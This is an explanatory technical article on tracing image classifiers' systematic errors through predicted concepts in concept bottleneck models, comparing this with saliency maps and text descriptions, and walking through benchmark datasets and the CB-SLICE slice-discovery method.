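# Explaining a classifier's systematic errors through predicted concepts, and how this compares with saliency maps and text descriptions

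## What is a systematic error, and what is a concept prediction?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "landbird" or "waterbird". Developers usually judge a classifier by its average accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. A systematic error is a mistake that a classifier makes repeatedly on inputs that share a describable property. An error slice is a group of inputs that share such a property and on which the classifier does markedly worse than average, such as waterbirds in front of a forest.

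One way to explain such errors is through concepts, which are human-understandable attributes such as "striped" or "lake background". The analyst examines which concepts the model predicts to be present or absent in the inputs it misclassifies. Two other widely used kinds of explanation are saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the output, and text descriptions, which state what the misclassified images have in common.

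### How a high average can coexist with a failing group

The usual illustration is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, they put 95% of the waterbirds (such as gulls, mallards and pelicans) in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land but only 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water but only 56 on land.

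The background predicts the label very well in these images, although it does not determine whether a bird is a waterbird. This is a spurious correlation, which means that an attribute is linked to a label in the training data but does not define it. A rule that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images, so a classifier could mislabel all of them and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy.

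Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern in a standard image network, ResNet-50, which reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. The network had fitted the training images in all four groups perfectly, so training accuracy did not reveal the gap.

*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) turns the idea into a formula. An attribute is an error attribute for a class y if

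e(S with y and the attribute) ≫ e(S with y but without the attribute),

where e is the error rate on the set S. The comparison stays within one class, so that waterbirds on land compete with other waterbirds and not with landbirds. One of the models that Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, trained on Waterbirds mislabelled 52% of the waterbirds on land and 8% of those on water. The sign "≫" sets no threshold, however, and error slices are often small. Here the validation data held just 44 waterbirds on land, so each image moved the error rate by more than two points.

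### Which inputs fail, what they share, and why

To diagnose a systematic error, one has to answer three separate questions: which inputs the model fails on, what those inputs have in common, and why the model fails on them. People often mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the next.

Suppose a clustering program returns forty misclassified waterbirds. It has identified which images the classifier gets wrong, but not why. The images may share a forest background, but they may also share dim light, a small bird and a lot of green, so whoever names the group "waterbirds on land" has already chosen among these properties. Showing that a shared property causes the errors is harder still. Konforti and colleagues' model did worse on landbirds when the background was water, but it still labelled 82% of those images correctly, so a water background alone cannot fully explain the remaining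 errors.

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) shows that a misleading correlation in the training data does not always cause a model to fail. In one experiment, they coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had its own colour in 99% of the training images. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, against 96.4% for a network with unbiased training data. A network trained to name the colour instead scored 99.97%, against 100% without the bias. The correlation was equally strong in both cases, but it greatly reduced accuracy only when the task was to name the digit. Nam and colleagues conclude that a network relies on the misleading attribute when that attribute is easier to learn than the intended one. Explaining why a model fails therefore requires evidence about the model as well as its data.

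### Concepts and concept predictions

Definitions of "concept" vary. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) defaults to the most common one, a notion that people can describe in natural language, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". A concept may refer to an object, a part, a colour, a texture or a whole scene.

A concept prediction, also called a concept activation, is a model's estimate, from 0 to 1, that a concept is present in an input. For a photograph of a gull among trees, a model might give 0.9 for "forest background" and 0.2 for "white breast". If the gull's breast is in fact white, the second prediction is wrong, and that error may be a clue to a wrong label. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) distinguishes soft predictions, which keep the value between 0 and 1, from hard ones, which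 round it to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5. Rounding removes intermediate values that can carry extra information about the label (a problem known as leakage), but it also lowers accuracy somewhat.

### Concept bottleneck models

Most classifiers go straight from pixels to a label and contain no unit that stands for "white breast". Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design that does. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept encoder g maps the input x to a list of concept predictions ĉ = g(x), and the label predictor f maps that list to the label, so that the output is ŷ = f(g(x)). The label predictor receives nothing except the concept predictions. (Notation varies: Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, swap the letters f and g.)

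One of the two applications in the original work was grading knee X-rays for arthritis. The encoder estimates ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and the label predictor computes a severity grade from those ten values. Koh and colleagues build such a model by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match human annotations. The model needs these annotations only during training.

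There are three ways to train the two parts. Let c be the true concepts, y the true label, and L_C and L_Y the penalties for wrong concepts and wrong labels.

- Independent training fits g to minimise L_C(g(x), c) and, separately, f to minimise L_Y(f(c), y). The label predictor sees only true concepts during training, but has to work with predicted ones afterwards.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
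- Joint training fits both parts at once to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c), where the number λ sets how much the concepts count.

If an encoder often misses bone spurs, an independently trained label predictor still relies on the bone-spur value as if a radiologist had supplied it. A sequentially trained predictor can give that value less weight because it was trained on the encoder's outputs, including its mistakes. In joint training, the bone-spur unit can stop tracking bone spurs if this makes the predicted grade more accurate. As λ approaches zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary classifier whose units need not correspond to any concept.

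On the X-rays, the joint and sequential bottleneck models had a slightly lower error than a standard network (0.418 against 0.441, on a grade from 0 to 3). They did worse than the standard network on a harder task, identifying 200 bird species using 112 attributes, where the joint model mislabelled 19.9% of the images and the sequential model 24.3%, against 17.5% for the standard network.

### Interventions

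An intervention sets a concept prediction to a chosen value and recomputes the output. If a radiologist changes the value for "bone spur" to "none" and the predicted grade falls, the grade depended on that value. An intervention can also correct a model. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted concepts with their true values, the typical error in the grade fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

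An intervention changes only a number inside the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. Correcting the value for "swelling" can improve the predicted grade, although treating the swelling would not cure the knee. An intervention is also only as meaningful as the concept prediction it replaces. In a joint model with a very small λ, the units no longer matched their concepts well, and inserting the true values made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

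### Concept activation vectors

A standard network has no unit labelled with a concept that an analyst can read or change, but a concept may still correspond to a direction in the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) showed how to find such a direction in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. For the concept "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

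The vector can be used to test whether the concept influences the network's score. If h(a) is the score for "zebra" given the activations a, then the slope ∇h(a) · v measures how the score changes when the activations move slightly in the striped direction. Kim and colleagues report the share of zebra pictures for which this slope is positive. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so they repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard concepts whose results are not stable.

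### Saliency maps and text descriptions

A saliency map is a heatmap that shows the estimated influence of each part of an input on the output. In the basic version, as Kim and colleagues describe it, the program computes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Bright areas mark large values. If a model has labelled a waterbird "landbird", the map might be bright over the trees, the beak, or both. Each map applies to one picture and one output, and it needs neither concept annotations nor a special architecture.

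A text description is a word or sentence that describes a group of errors. It usually comes from a separate model that connects images with language. One such model, CLIP, places images and sentences in a common space, where an image lies close to a sentence that fits it. Konforti and colleagues compare their method with two that produce text descriptions, Domino and Bias-to-Text. Domino starts from a list of candidate sentences, such as "a photo of a bird in a forest", and picks the one that best distinguishes the group of errors from the rest of its class. Bias-to-Text writes a caption for each image, extracts keywords, and keeps those that fit the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones.

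### Four recurring test datasets

Researchers who want to check an explanation need errors whose source they know. Some therefore plant an error, which means deliberately building a failure into a model, usually through its training data. Konforti and colleagues use four datasets with known error groups. The table gives the number of training images in each group and the validation accuracy of a sequentially trained concept bottleneck model.

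| Dataset | Error group (training images) | Accuracy | Comparison group (training images) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water (184) | 81.9% | Landbirds on land (3,498) | 99.9% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land (56) | 47.7% | Waterbirds on water (1,057) | 92.1% |
| CelebA | Blond men (1,387) | 76.9% | Other men (66,874) | 96.6% |
| CelebA | Women without lipstick (no count given) | 68.4% | Women with lipstick (no count given) | 98.3% |
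| MetaShift | Cats outdoors (150) | 56.0% | Cats indoors (745) | 93.2% |
| MetaShift | Dogs indoors (150) | 48.0% | Dogs outdoors (745) | 94.4% |
| MNIST-Sum | 1 and 1, not red (25) | 0.0% | 1 and 1, red (225) | 100.0% |
| MNIST-Sum | 2 and 2 (25) | 0.0% | 1 and 3 (250) | 98.4% |

The Waterbirds concepts are 112 bird attributes and four backgrounds (bamboo forest, forest, lake and ocean). The attribute labels follow Koh and colleagues, who assigned them by species rather than by photograph. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings. A concept prediction that disagrees with the label may therefore be correct for the individual bird. The bottleneck did not protect these models from the influence of the background. An ordinary network labelled 75.0% of the waterbirds on land correctly, well above the 47.7% in the table. This may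 be partly because the four background concepts give the label predictor direct information about the background.

MNIST-Sum is an artificial dataset in which each image shows two handwritten digits from 0 to 3 side by side, and the label is their sum. Eight concepts encode the digits and a ninth encodes the colour red. Konforti and colleagues created one spurious correlation by colouring 90% of the pairs of ones red, and one rare group by keeping only 10% of the pairs of twos.

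*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) consists of real photographs from Visual Genome, a large annotated collection, sorted by what else appears in them into 12,868 sets such as "cat with sink". For the task of telling cats from dogs, Liang and Zou made outdoor cats and indoor dogs the minorities. The groups differ between versions of the dataset. *HSFM* (2026), for example, uses cats on sofas and beds and dogs near benches and bikes for training, and both animals near shelves for testing. Konforti and colleagues used CLIP to label the concepts in their version, so even the "true" concepts are a model's output.

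Waterbirds and CelebA are long-standing benchmarks for finding error slices. Zhang et al. (2025) argue in *GH-ESD* that the spurious correlations in these benchmarks are simplified and leave out the spatial relations that matter in tasks such as object detection.

CelebA holds about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Its correlations were already in the photographs, and nobody planted an error. Konforti and colleagues use sex as the label and the other 39 attributes as concepts. In the training images, 94% of blond people are women, which makes blond men an error group.

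The group of women is less clearly defined. In their main text, Konforti and colleagues describe it as women with heavy makeup, citing Nam and colleagues. Their accuracy table instead divides women by lipstick, with much lower accuracy for those without it, and their table of group sizes divides women by hair colour. Nam and colleagues had set the task the other way round, with hair colour and heavy makeup as labels and sex as the misleading attribute. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022), which follows their set-up, gives blond men and women without makeup as examples that run against the correlation. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) also treats heavy makeup and lipstick as attributes that bias a gender classifier. Women with heavy makeup should therefore be the easy cases, so "with" in the main text is most likely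 a slip for "without". The measured failure is on women without lipstick, a group that probably overlaps a good deal with women without heavy makeup but is not identical to it.

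## How does a pattern of present and absent concepts explain an error?

A concept bottleneck model computes its label from its concept predictions alone, so if it labels a landbird "waterbird", an analyst can list the values that produced the label and compare each with the image. The values might be, for example, "medium size" present, "lake background" present and "webbed feet" absent. Each concept falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the model predicted it present or absent and whether that prediction was right.

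### The four cases

| Prediction | Right or wrong | Example | What it suggests if the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Right | The bird is in front of a lake, and the encoder detects the lake | The encoder handles this concept well, but the label predictor may give it too much weight |
| Present | Wrong | The bird is small, and the encoder predicts "medium size" | Something in the image resembles the concept or usually accompanies it |
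| Absent | Right | The bird has no webbed feet, and the encoder predicts none | The input lacks an attribute that the label predictor relies on |
| Absent | Wrong | The bird has webbed feet, but the encoder misses them | The attribute may be hidden, or may look different from the training examples |

Several concepts together often reveal more about an error than one alone. An encoder that misses a handwritten 3 and detects no other digit has failed to recognise the shape, whereas one that detects a 2 instead has confused two digits. The values before rounding also help, because 0.51 and 0.99 both count as "present" but only 0.99 indicates a confident mistake.

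An analyst needs true concept labels to tell whether a concept prediction is wrong. Konforti and colleagues mark each concept in their explanations as correctly or incorrectly predicted, using the labels on their validation images. Such labels may be imperfect, like the CLIP-generated ones in MetaShift and the species-level ones in Waterbirds.

### Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones

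A bottleneck model can predict the wrong label in two ways. In an encoder failure, the encoder predicts a concept incorrectly, and the label predictor would have produced the right label from the true value. In a label predictor failure, the encoder predicts every concept correctly but the label predictor still computes the wrong label, usually because the combination of concepts was rare in training. The distinction matters when choosing a fix, because new training images that help the encoder recognize a concept will do little for a label predictor that was trained on few examples of a combination.

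To tell whether an error comes from misread concepts or from the label predictor, the analyst replaces all the predicted concepts with the true ones and recomputes the label. In the notation of *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), the full list of true concepts is c̃ and the model's new label is ỹ = f(c̃). If the new label is right, the misread concepts caused the error. If it is still wrong, the label predictor fails even on correct input.

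A small invented example shows the arithmetic. A linear label predictor uses three concepts, each with the value 1 (present) or 0 (absent):

score = 2 × medium size + 2 × lake background + 2 × webbed feet − 3

A positive score means "waterbird" and a negative score means "landbird". The values in the table stand for size, lake and feet, in that order.

| Bird | Predicted values | Score and label | True values | Score and label with true values |
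|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: small landbird on a lake | 1, 1, 0 | +1, waterbird (wrong) | 0, 1, 0 | −1, landbird (right) |
| B: small waterbird in a forest | 0, 0, 1 | −1, landbird (wrong) | 0, 0, 1 | −1, landbird (wrong) |
| C: small waterbird in a forest | 0, 0, 0 | −3, landbird (wrong) | 0, 0, 1 | −1, landbird (wrong) |
| D: small waterbird in a forest | 1, 0, 1 | +1, waterbird (right) | 0, 0, 1 | −1, landbird (wrong) |

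The error on Bird A comes from the encoder, which predicted a medium size for a small bird. Correcting that value changes the label to "landbird", which is right. Setting "lake background" to 0 instead would have the same effect, although the encoder predicted the lake correctly. A correctly predicted concept can therefore strongly influence a wrong label.

The label predictor causes the error on Bird B. All three concept values are correct, so replacing them with the true values changes nothing. Webbed feet add 2 points, which does not outweigh the −3 when the bird is neither medium-sized nor on a lake. A larger weight for webbed feet would fix the error, but training is unlikely to produce one if nearly all the waterbirds in the training data were on water.

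With bird C, both the encoder and the label predictor fail. The encoder misses the webbed feet, and correcting this raises the score from −3 to −1 without changing the label. With bird D, their faults cancel out. The encoder wrongly predicts "medium size", which adds enough points for the label predictor to give the right label, so correcting the concept makes the label wrong.

Bird D also shows why the result depends on how the model was trained. The true-concept test removes the mismatch between training and use that *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes if the label predictor was trained independently. It creates a mismatch if the predictor was trained sequentially, on the encoder's output. If the encoder labels most small waterbirds as medium-sized, a sequentially trained predictor can learn to rely on that error and then fail when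 given the correct size. A wrong label after the replacement still shows that the predictor fails on the true concepts, but the reason may be the encoder errors in its training data.

The list of concepts may also be incomplete. If a landbird and a waterbird have the same true values on every listed concept, no label predictor can label both correctly from those values. The test would then count the error as a label predictor failure, although the incomplete list caused it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) examines this problem with synthetic robots and a concept list that omits foot shape. Three of the models in the study let additional information from the image reach the label predictor, which could in principle compensate for the missing concept. But none of the three outperformed an ordinary network, even when all the listed concepts were corrected.

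In one of them, ProbCBM, a correction can also have almost no effect. This model represents "present" and "absent" by two learned lists of numbers, which are nearly identical for a concept that its detector cannot recognise. The encoder may therefore still have caused the error even if the label stays wrong after such a correction. The test is easiest to interpret in a plain bottleneck model with a complete concept list, which is also the setting that Konforti and colleagues' method, CB-SLICE, assumes.

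### Misread digits and a misjudged bird size

The clearest encoder failures come from MNIST-Sum, a dataset where a model adds two handwritten digits. In one group of errors that Konforti and colleagues found, the image shows two threes, but the encoder predicts that "2" is present on the right and "3" is absent there. The label predictor adds 3 and 2 and gives 5 instead of 6. In another group, the image shows 0 and 2, but the encoder predicts 0 and 0, so the model gives 0 instead of 2. In both groups, the label predictor correctly adds the digits it receives.

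Konforti and colleagues conclude that the encoder mistakes certain handwritten forms of 3 for a 2. The accuracy figures are consistent with unusual handwriting as the cause. The sequentially trained model labelled 93.2% of the pairs of threes correctly, so at most about 17 of the 250 pairs in the validation data can contain a 3 misread in this way, and the encoder does not generally misread threes on the right. The misread threes probably have a similar shape, but the dataset has no concept for shape. The concept predictions show which digit the encoder confused with which, but a person has to look at the images to find out why.

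In one group of Waterbirds images, which show landbirds in front of water, the encoder wrongly predicts "medium size" and the model labels the birds "waterbird". About 94% of the birds labeled "medium size" in the dataset are waterbirds, and the share is close to 100% among medium-sized birds in front of a lake. A label predictor trained on these data will treat medium size and a lake together as strong evidence for a waterbird. The error therefore comes from the combination of a lake that is really there and an incorrect size, much as it did for bird A.

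This would explain why the model still labels most landbirds on water correctly, since it would mislabel them mainly when the encoder also gets their size wrong. A text description such as "ocean" or "beach" would fit the correctly labelled birds just as well.

The diagnosis is based on the concept predictions and counts from the dataset. The counts make it plausible that "medium size" pushes the label towards "waterbird", but they describe the data, not the label predictor's weights. Setting "medium size" to its true value in these images and counting how many labels become right would test this directly. The encoder may have misjudged the size because it learned to infer size partly from the background, since medium-sized birds are mostly waterbirds and waterbirds are mostly in front of water. The lake would then influence the label both openly and through the size prediction. *Assessing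 Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns in general that explanations become unreliable when a model detects concepts through such spurious cues.

Konforti and colleagues describe a similar group in which the encoder predicts "medium size", no black bill and no small size. They give a value of about 0 for landbirds and 0.15 for waterbirds, and write the first as the probability of the class given these concepts. But with only two classes, such probabilities would have to add up to 1, and these don't. The figures may instead be the share of each class that has the combination. If so, the combination would still favour "waterbird", but the figures would not be the probability that a bird with these concepts is a waterbird.

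### Correct concepts and a wrong label

The sequentially trained model labelled every red pair of ones in MNIST-Sum correctly and every uncoloured pair incorrectly. Konforti and colleagues found that the encoder had predicted the relevant concepts correctly in the group of errors corresponding to the uncoloured pairs. The model's other results support this, because it labelled at least 97.6% of the images correctly when a single 1 appeared on either side of a 0 or a 2, so the encoder recognises ones in both positions.

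The label predictor in this experiment is a single linear layer, which might seem too simple to add two digits. In fact it is capable of doing so. Let a and b be the two digits, and let the layer give each possible sum k the score

2k(a + b) − k² = (a + b)² − (k − (a + b))².

The left-hand side is linear in the digit concepts, since each digit contributes 2k times its value. The right-hand side is largest when k equals a + b. For two ones, the sums 1, 2 and 3 get the scores 3, 4 and 3, so the layer would correctly choose 2. The failure must therefore come from training, not from the form of the label predictor.

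The training data may explain the error. Every red image has the sum 2, so the label predictor can use the colour without learning that two ones make 2. Without the colour, it has to rely on the digits, and a 1 on the left appears in 750 training images with the sums 1, 3 or 4 but in only 25 uncoloured images with the sum 2. The informative concept prediction is therefore "red: absent". Because this prediction is correct, an analyst who looked only for wrong concept predictions would miss it.

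Pairs of twos, which are just as rare in the training data, fail similarly but without a misleading colour. The encoder detects a 2 on both sides, but the model gives the sum as 5. An ordinary network without a bottleneck also got every pair of twos wrong, though it labelled 35.7% of the uncoloured pairs correctly. Too few examples can cause errors in either kind of model, while the reliance on red caused more errors in the bottleneck model.

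One example from real photographs is a group of misclassified blond men in CelebA. The concepts in the explanation include "blonde hair" and the absence of a big nose, and the encoder predicted them correctly. Konforti and colleagues report that about 1.5% of men and 22% of women have this combination. If these shares hold in the training images, about 1,000 men and 21,000 women have it, and "female" is the right label for about 95% of these people. A label predictor that learned this pattern would tend to mislabel the men even with perfect concept predictions.

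This diagnosis is weaker than the one for the digits because an explanation lists only the five highest-ranked of CelebA's 39 concepts. The encoder may have mispredicted some of the other 34, so five correct predictions do not establish that the label predictor failed. Replacing all 39 predicted values with the true ones would show whether it did.

These cases contradict a claim that Konforti and colleagues make when they introduce their method. They argue that because labels depend on concept predictions, "systematic errors must originate from these concept predictions". Yet they later report groups in which all the concepts in the explanation are correct, and they attribute those errors to the label predictor. Labels in a bottleneck model do depend on the predicted concepts, so an analyst can always state which concept values led to a wrong label, but those values may all be correct. Elsewhere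 they write more cautiously that errors "typically" arise from mispredicted concepts.

### Earlier diagnoses based on attributes

Researchers used attributes to describe classifiers' failures well before the recent interest in concept bottleneck models. Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh (2014), in *Towards Transparent Systems*, produced "specification sheets" that list the conditions under which an image classifier is likely to fail. They studied one classifier that recognised 60 celebrities and another that recognised 37 animal species. People had annotated 73 attributes for the faces and 85 for the animals.

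The method first sorts the misclassified images into clusters. For each cluster, it fits a linear classifier that separates these images from the correctly classified ones using as few attributes as possible. It then moves each misclassified image to the cluster whose classifier gives it the highest score, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. The attributes used by a cluster's final classifier form its description. Attributes with positive weights are typically present in the cluster's images, and those with negative weights are typically absent. For example, one cluster of misclassified animals is described as small, having pads and not strong.

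The celebrity and animal classifiers used predicted attributes as their input, so they closely resemble concept bottleneck models. But Bansal and colleagues built the sheets from the human annotations, so a sheet could show that a classifier failed on small animals, but not whether the attribute "small" had been predicted for those animals. Apart from this input, they used predicted attributes only for automatic warnings of likely failure. On faces, the warnings predicted failure somewhat better than the classifier's own confidence did (0.68 against 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and on animals the two were equal at 0.77. Bansal and colleagues describe the links between attributes and failures as correlations that need not be causal.

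*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a forerunner of the true-concept test, applied to a system that writes captions for photographs. The system's detector lists words that fit the image, its language model turns the words into 500 candidate sentences without access to the image, and its reranker chooses the best sentence. The researchers paid crowdworkers to correct the output of one of these parts, ran the rest of the system on the corrected version, and had people judge the new caption.

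Before any correction, people found 57.8% of 1,000 captions satisfactory. The share rose to 68.0% with a corrected detector, 59.3% with a corrected language model and 73.6% with a corrected reranker. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. But corrections did not always help. When workers removed the false word "computer" from the detector's list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the caption got worse. The language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and generated a caption about a person instead. As with bird D, a correct input exposed a weakness in a later part of the system.

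Two years later, *Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018) compared what the images contained with what the same captioning system's detector reported. The detector reported a cat in 20% of the images, although only 3.8% contained one, so at least four in five of these reports were false. The word "cat" was among the best predictors of whether people would find a caption satisfactory. In a group of images where the detector reported baseball words, captions were mostly wrong if it also reported a kite. In these cases the detector reported a concept that was absent, and a list of the images' true contents would not reveal that.

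Nushi and colleagues also trained decision trees to predict which captions would be unsatisfactory. Trees that used the detector's words were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 75.6% for trees that used words supplied by people. This suggests that what a system detects can be at least as informative about its failures as what is actually in the image. The small gap does not prove that the detector's words are better, because the two sets of trees worked on differently grouped images.

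Karimi, Heidarshenas and Edmonson (2022), in *Providing Error Detection for Deep Learning Image Classifiers Using Self-Explainability*, used missing and unexpected concepts to flag possible errors without knowing the true label. Their network predicts both a traffic sign's class and a set of concepts, such as "circle", "red" or "two cars". The program flags an error if the predicted concepts differ in any way from those the predicted class should have. If the network predicts "end of speed limit 80" but also detects two cars, one of the two predictions must be wrong.

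The check cannot catch a confusion between signs with the same concepts. "No passing" and "end of no passing zone" both show two cars, so this concept does not help tell them apart. Karimi and colleagues tested the check on images they had altered to mislead the network. Under the strongest alteration, the network made 88 errors per 100 images, and the check caught 72 of them. Comparing the classes predicted by two ordinary networks caught 77, and combining the concept check with a second network caught 86. These figures leave out false alarms.

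This network predicts the concepts alongside the label and does not use them to determine it. A mismatch between the concepts and the label is therefore a sign of an error but does not explain it. Karimi and colleagues judged that models that compute the label from the explanation would not suit their purpose, because a wrong explanation can produce a wrong label that agrees with it. For example, a bottleneck model might misread a landbird on a lake as medium-sized and so label it "waterbird". The label fits the predicted concepts, so someone can find the mistake only by comparing those concepts with the bird.

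## How are the concepts behind a whole group of errors found?

An analyst can compare predicted concepts with the image for a handful of errors, but rarely for all of them. The jointly trained bottleneck model that Konforti and colleagues built for Waterbirds mislabelled about 95 of 3,696 validation images. Each image has 116 concept predictions, so checking every error means reading about 11,000 values. CB-SLICE, the method Konforti and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, sorts the misclassified images into groups and lists a few concepts for each.

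The method needs a trained concept bottleneck model and a set of validation images with true labels and true concepts. It discards every image that the model labelled correctly. Among the remaining images, it looks for concepts that could change the label, groups the images by their values on these concepts, and picks out the concepts that distinguish each group. A separate score ranks the groups so the analyst knows where to start.

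### Ranking concepts by their effect on the label

To rank the concepts, CB-SLICE estimates how much an intervention on each one would change the model's output. The score is the expected change in target prediction, or ECTP. For concept i in one image, it is

T_i = (1 − ĉ_i) · D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉ_i · D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ).

Here ĉ_i is the concept prediction and ŷ is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the labels. The symbols ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ stand for the same list after an intervention that sets the concept to 0 (absent) or 1 (present). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new list of probabilities p lies from an old list q:

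D(p ‖ q) = Σ p_l ln(p_l / q_l),

where the sum runs over the labels l. The divergence is zero if the two lists are identical, and it has no upper limit.

The weights (1 − ĉ_i) and ĉ_i come from the score's original purpose. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* introduced the score to help a person with limited time decide which concepts to correct when a model is in use. A concept's true value is unknown until that person checks it, so the score weights each possible correction by the model's estimate of how likely it is.

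Correcting concepts in a good order can greatly reduce the number of corrections needed. On photographs of birds, correcting the most uncertain concepts first halved the error after 12 corrections, while random order took 43. On photographs of skin conditions, ECTP was the best of the rules that do not require true concept values. Correcting the concepts with the largest error |ĉ_i − c_i| first worked exceptionally well on every dataset, but this rule requires the true value c_i.

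CB-SLICE averages the score over all misclassified images with the same true label and keeps the ten highest-ranked concepts for each label. Averaging within each class prevents a class with many errors from determining the whole list. Waterbirds has two classes, so this filter keeps between 10 and 20 of the 116 concepts. When Konforti and colleagues removed the filter from the jointly trained Waterbirds model, the groups CB-SLICE found matched the known error groups less well.

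### How a confident mistake can rank low

The weights have a drawback when the aim is to explain errors. The following example uses invented numbers and is not from the CB-SLICE paper. A model labels a landbird "waterbird" with probability 0.9 and "landbird" with probability 0.1. It has wrongly predicted "medium size", and setting this concept to absent would reverse the two probabilities. The divergence is then

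0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.9) + 0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 1.76.

Konforti and colleagues' label predictor receives rounded concept values, so predictions of 0.6 and 0.99 both reach it as 1. Setting the concept to 1 therefore doesn't change its output, and only the first term of the score remains. The table compares an uncertain and a confident prediction of "medium size" with a concept that hardly affects the label.

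| Concept | Prediction | Label probabilities after setting it to 0 | Divergence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium size, uncertain | 0.60 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.76 | 0.40 × 1.76 ≈ 0.70 |
| Medium size, confident | 0.99 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.76 | 0.01 × 1.76 ≈ 0.018 |
| Minor concept | 0.50 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.044 | 0.50 × 0.044 ≈ 0.022 |

Correcting "medium size" would fix the label in both of the first two rows, but its score is about 40 times lower when the encoder was confident. The confident mistake even ranks below the minor concept, whose correction would leave the label wrong. A concept that the encoder confidently mispredicts in many images could therefore drop out before grouping. A concept that it predicts confidently and correctly, such as "red: absent" for the uncoloured pairs of ones in MNIST-Sum, could also drop out.

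The published results do not show how often this happens. On Waterbirds, "medium size" passed the filter and appears in the explanations. On MNIST-Sum, Konforti and colleagues found a group with what they call high confidence in an incorrect concept prediction. But the filter keeps up to ten concepts per class and that dataset has only nine, so the filter removed none.

CB-SLICE works on validation images with known concepts, so instead of guessing the correction, it could set each concept to its true value and measure the change in the output. Both "medium size" rows would then score 1.76. However, every correctly predicted concept would score zero, so this version would miss "red: absent". Using the divergence without the weights would avoid both problems, but it would rank concepts only by influence, regardless of how likely the encoder is to get them wrong.

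### Grouping the misclassified images

CB-SLICE next converts the remaining concept predictions into logits, h_i = ln(ĉ_i / (1 − ĉ_i)). A prediction of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. This widens the gap between a fairly confident prediction (0.9) and a very confident one (0.99) from 0.09 to 2.4. Logits also tend to follow a bell curve more closely than the original predictions, which suits the next step.

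That step fits a Gaussian mixture model. It treats the misclassified images as points that come from several overlapping clouds, and each cloud becomes one slice. An image x with the logits h belongs to slice S_j with the probability

P(S_j | x) = α_j N(h | μ_j, V_j) / Σ α_n N(h | μ_n, V_n).

The centre of the cloud is μ_j, its spread in each direction is V_j, and α_j is the share of images it accounts for. N is the normal density, and the sum in the denominator runs over all slices n. An image can belong partly to several slices. The model omits correlations between concepts within a slice to keep the computation manageable.

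Training adjusts the centres, spreads and shares to minimise

L = L_GMM + λ (L_true + L_pred).

The first part, L_GMM = −Σ ln(Σ α_j N(h | μ_j, V_j)), is small if the clouds fit the points well. Its outer sum runs over the misclassified images and its inner sum over the slices. For the other two parts, CB-SLICE trains two linear classifiers whose only input is an image's slice probabilities. One is trained to output the image's true concepts, and the other its predicted concepts. L_true and L_pred are their binary cross-entropy losses, which grow as a classifier gives less probability to the right answer. The number λ sets the weight of these two losses.

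The true concepts are needed because the logits contain only what the encoder predicted. Suppose the encoder predicts "medium size" for two misclassified birds, one medium-sized and one small. Their logits could be identical, although the encoder got the size wrong only for the small bird. L_true rewards slices whose members share true concepts, and L_pred rewards slices whose members share predictions. Together they favour slices in which the encoder makes the same mistake on every image.

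*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) earlier fitted a similar mixture to all the validation images. It groups images by their CLIP representation, true label and predicted label, so that a slice tends to contain one type of error. CB-SLICE replaces the CLIP representation with concept logits, and the two labels with true and predicted concepts.

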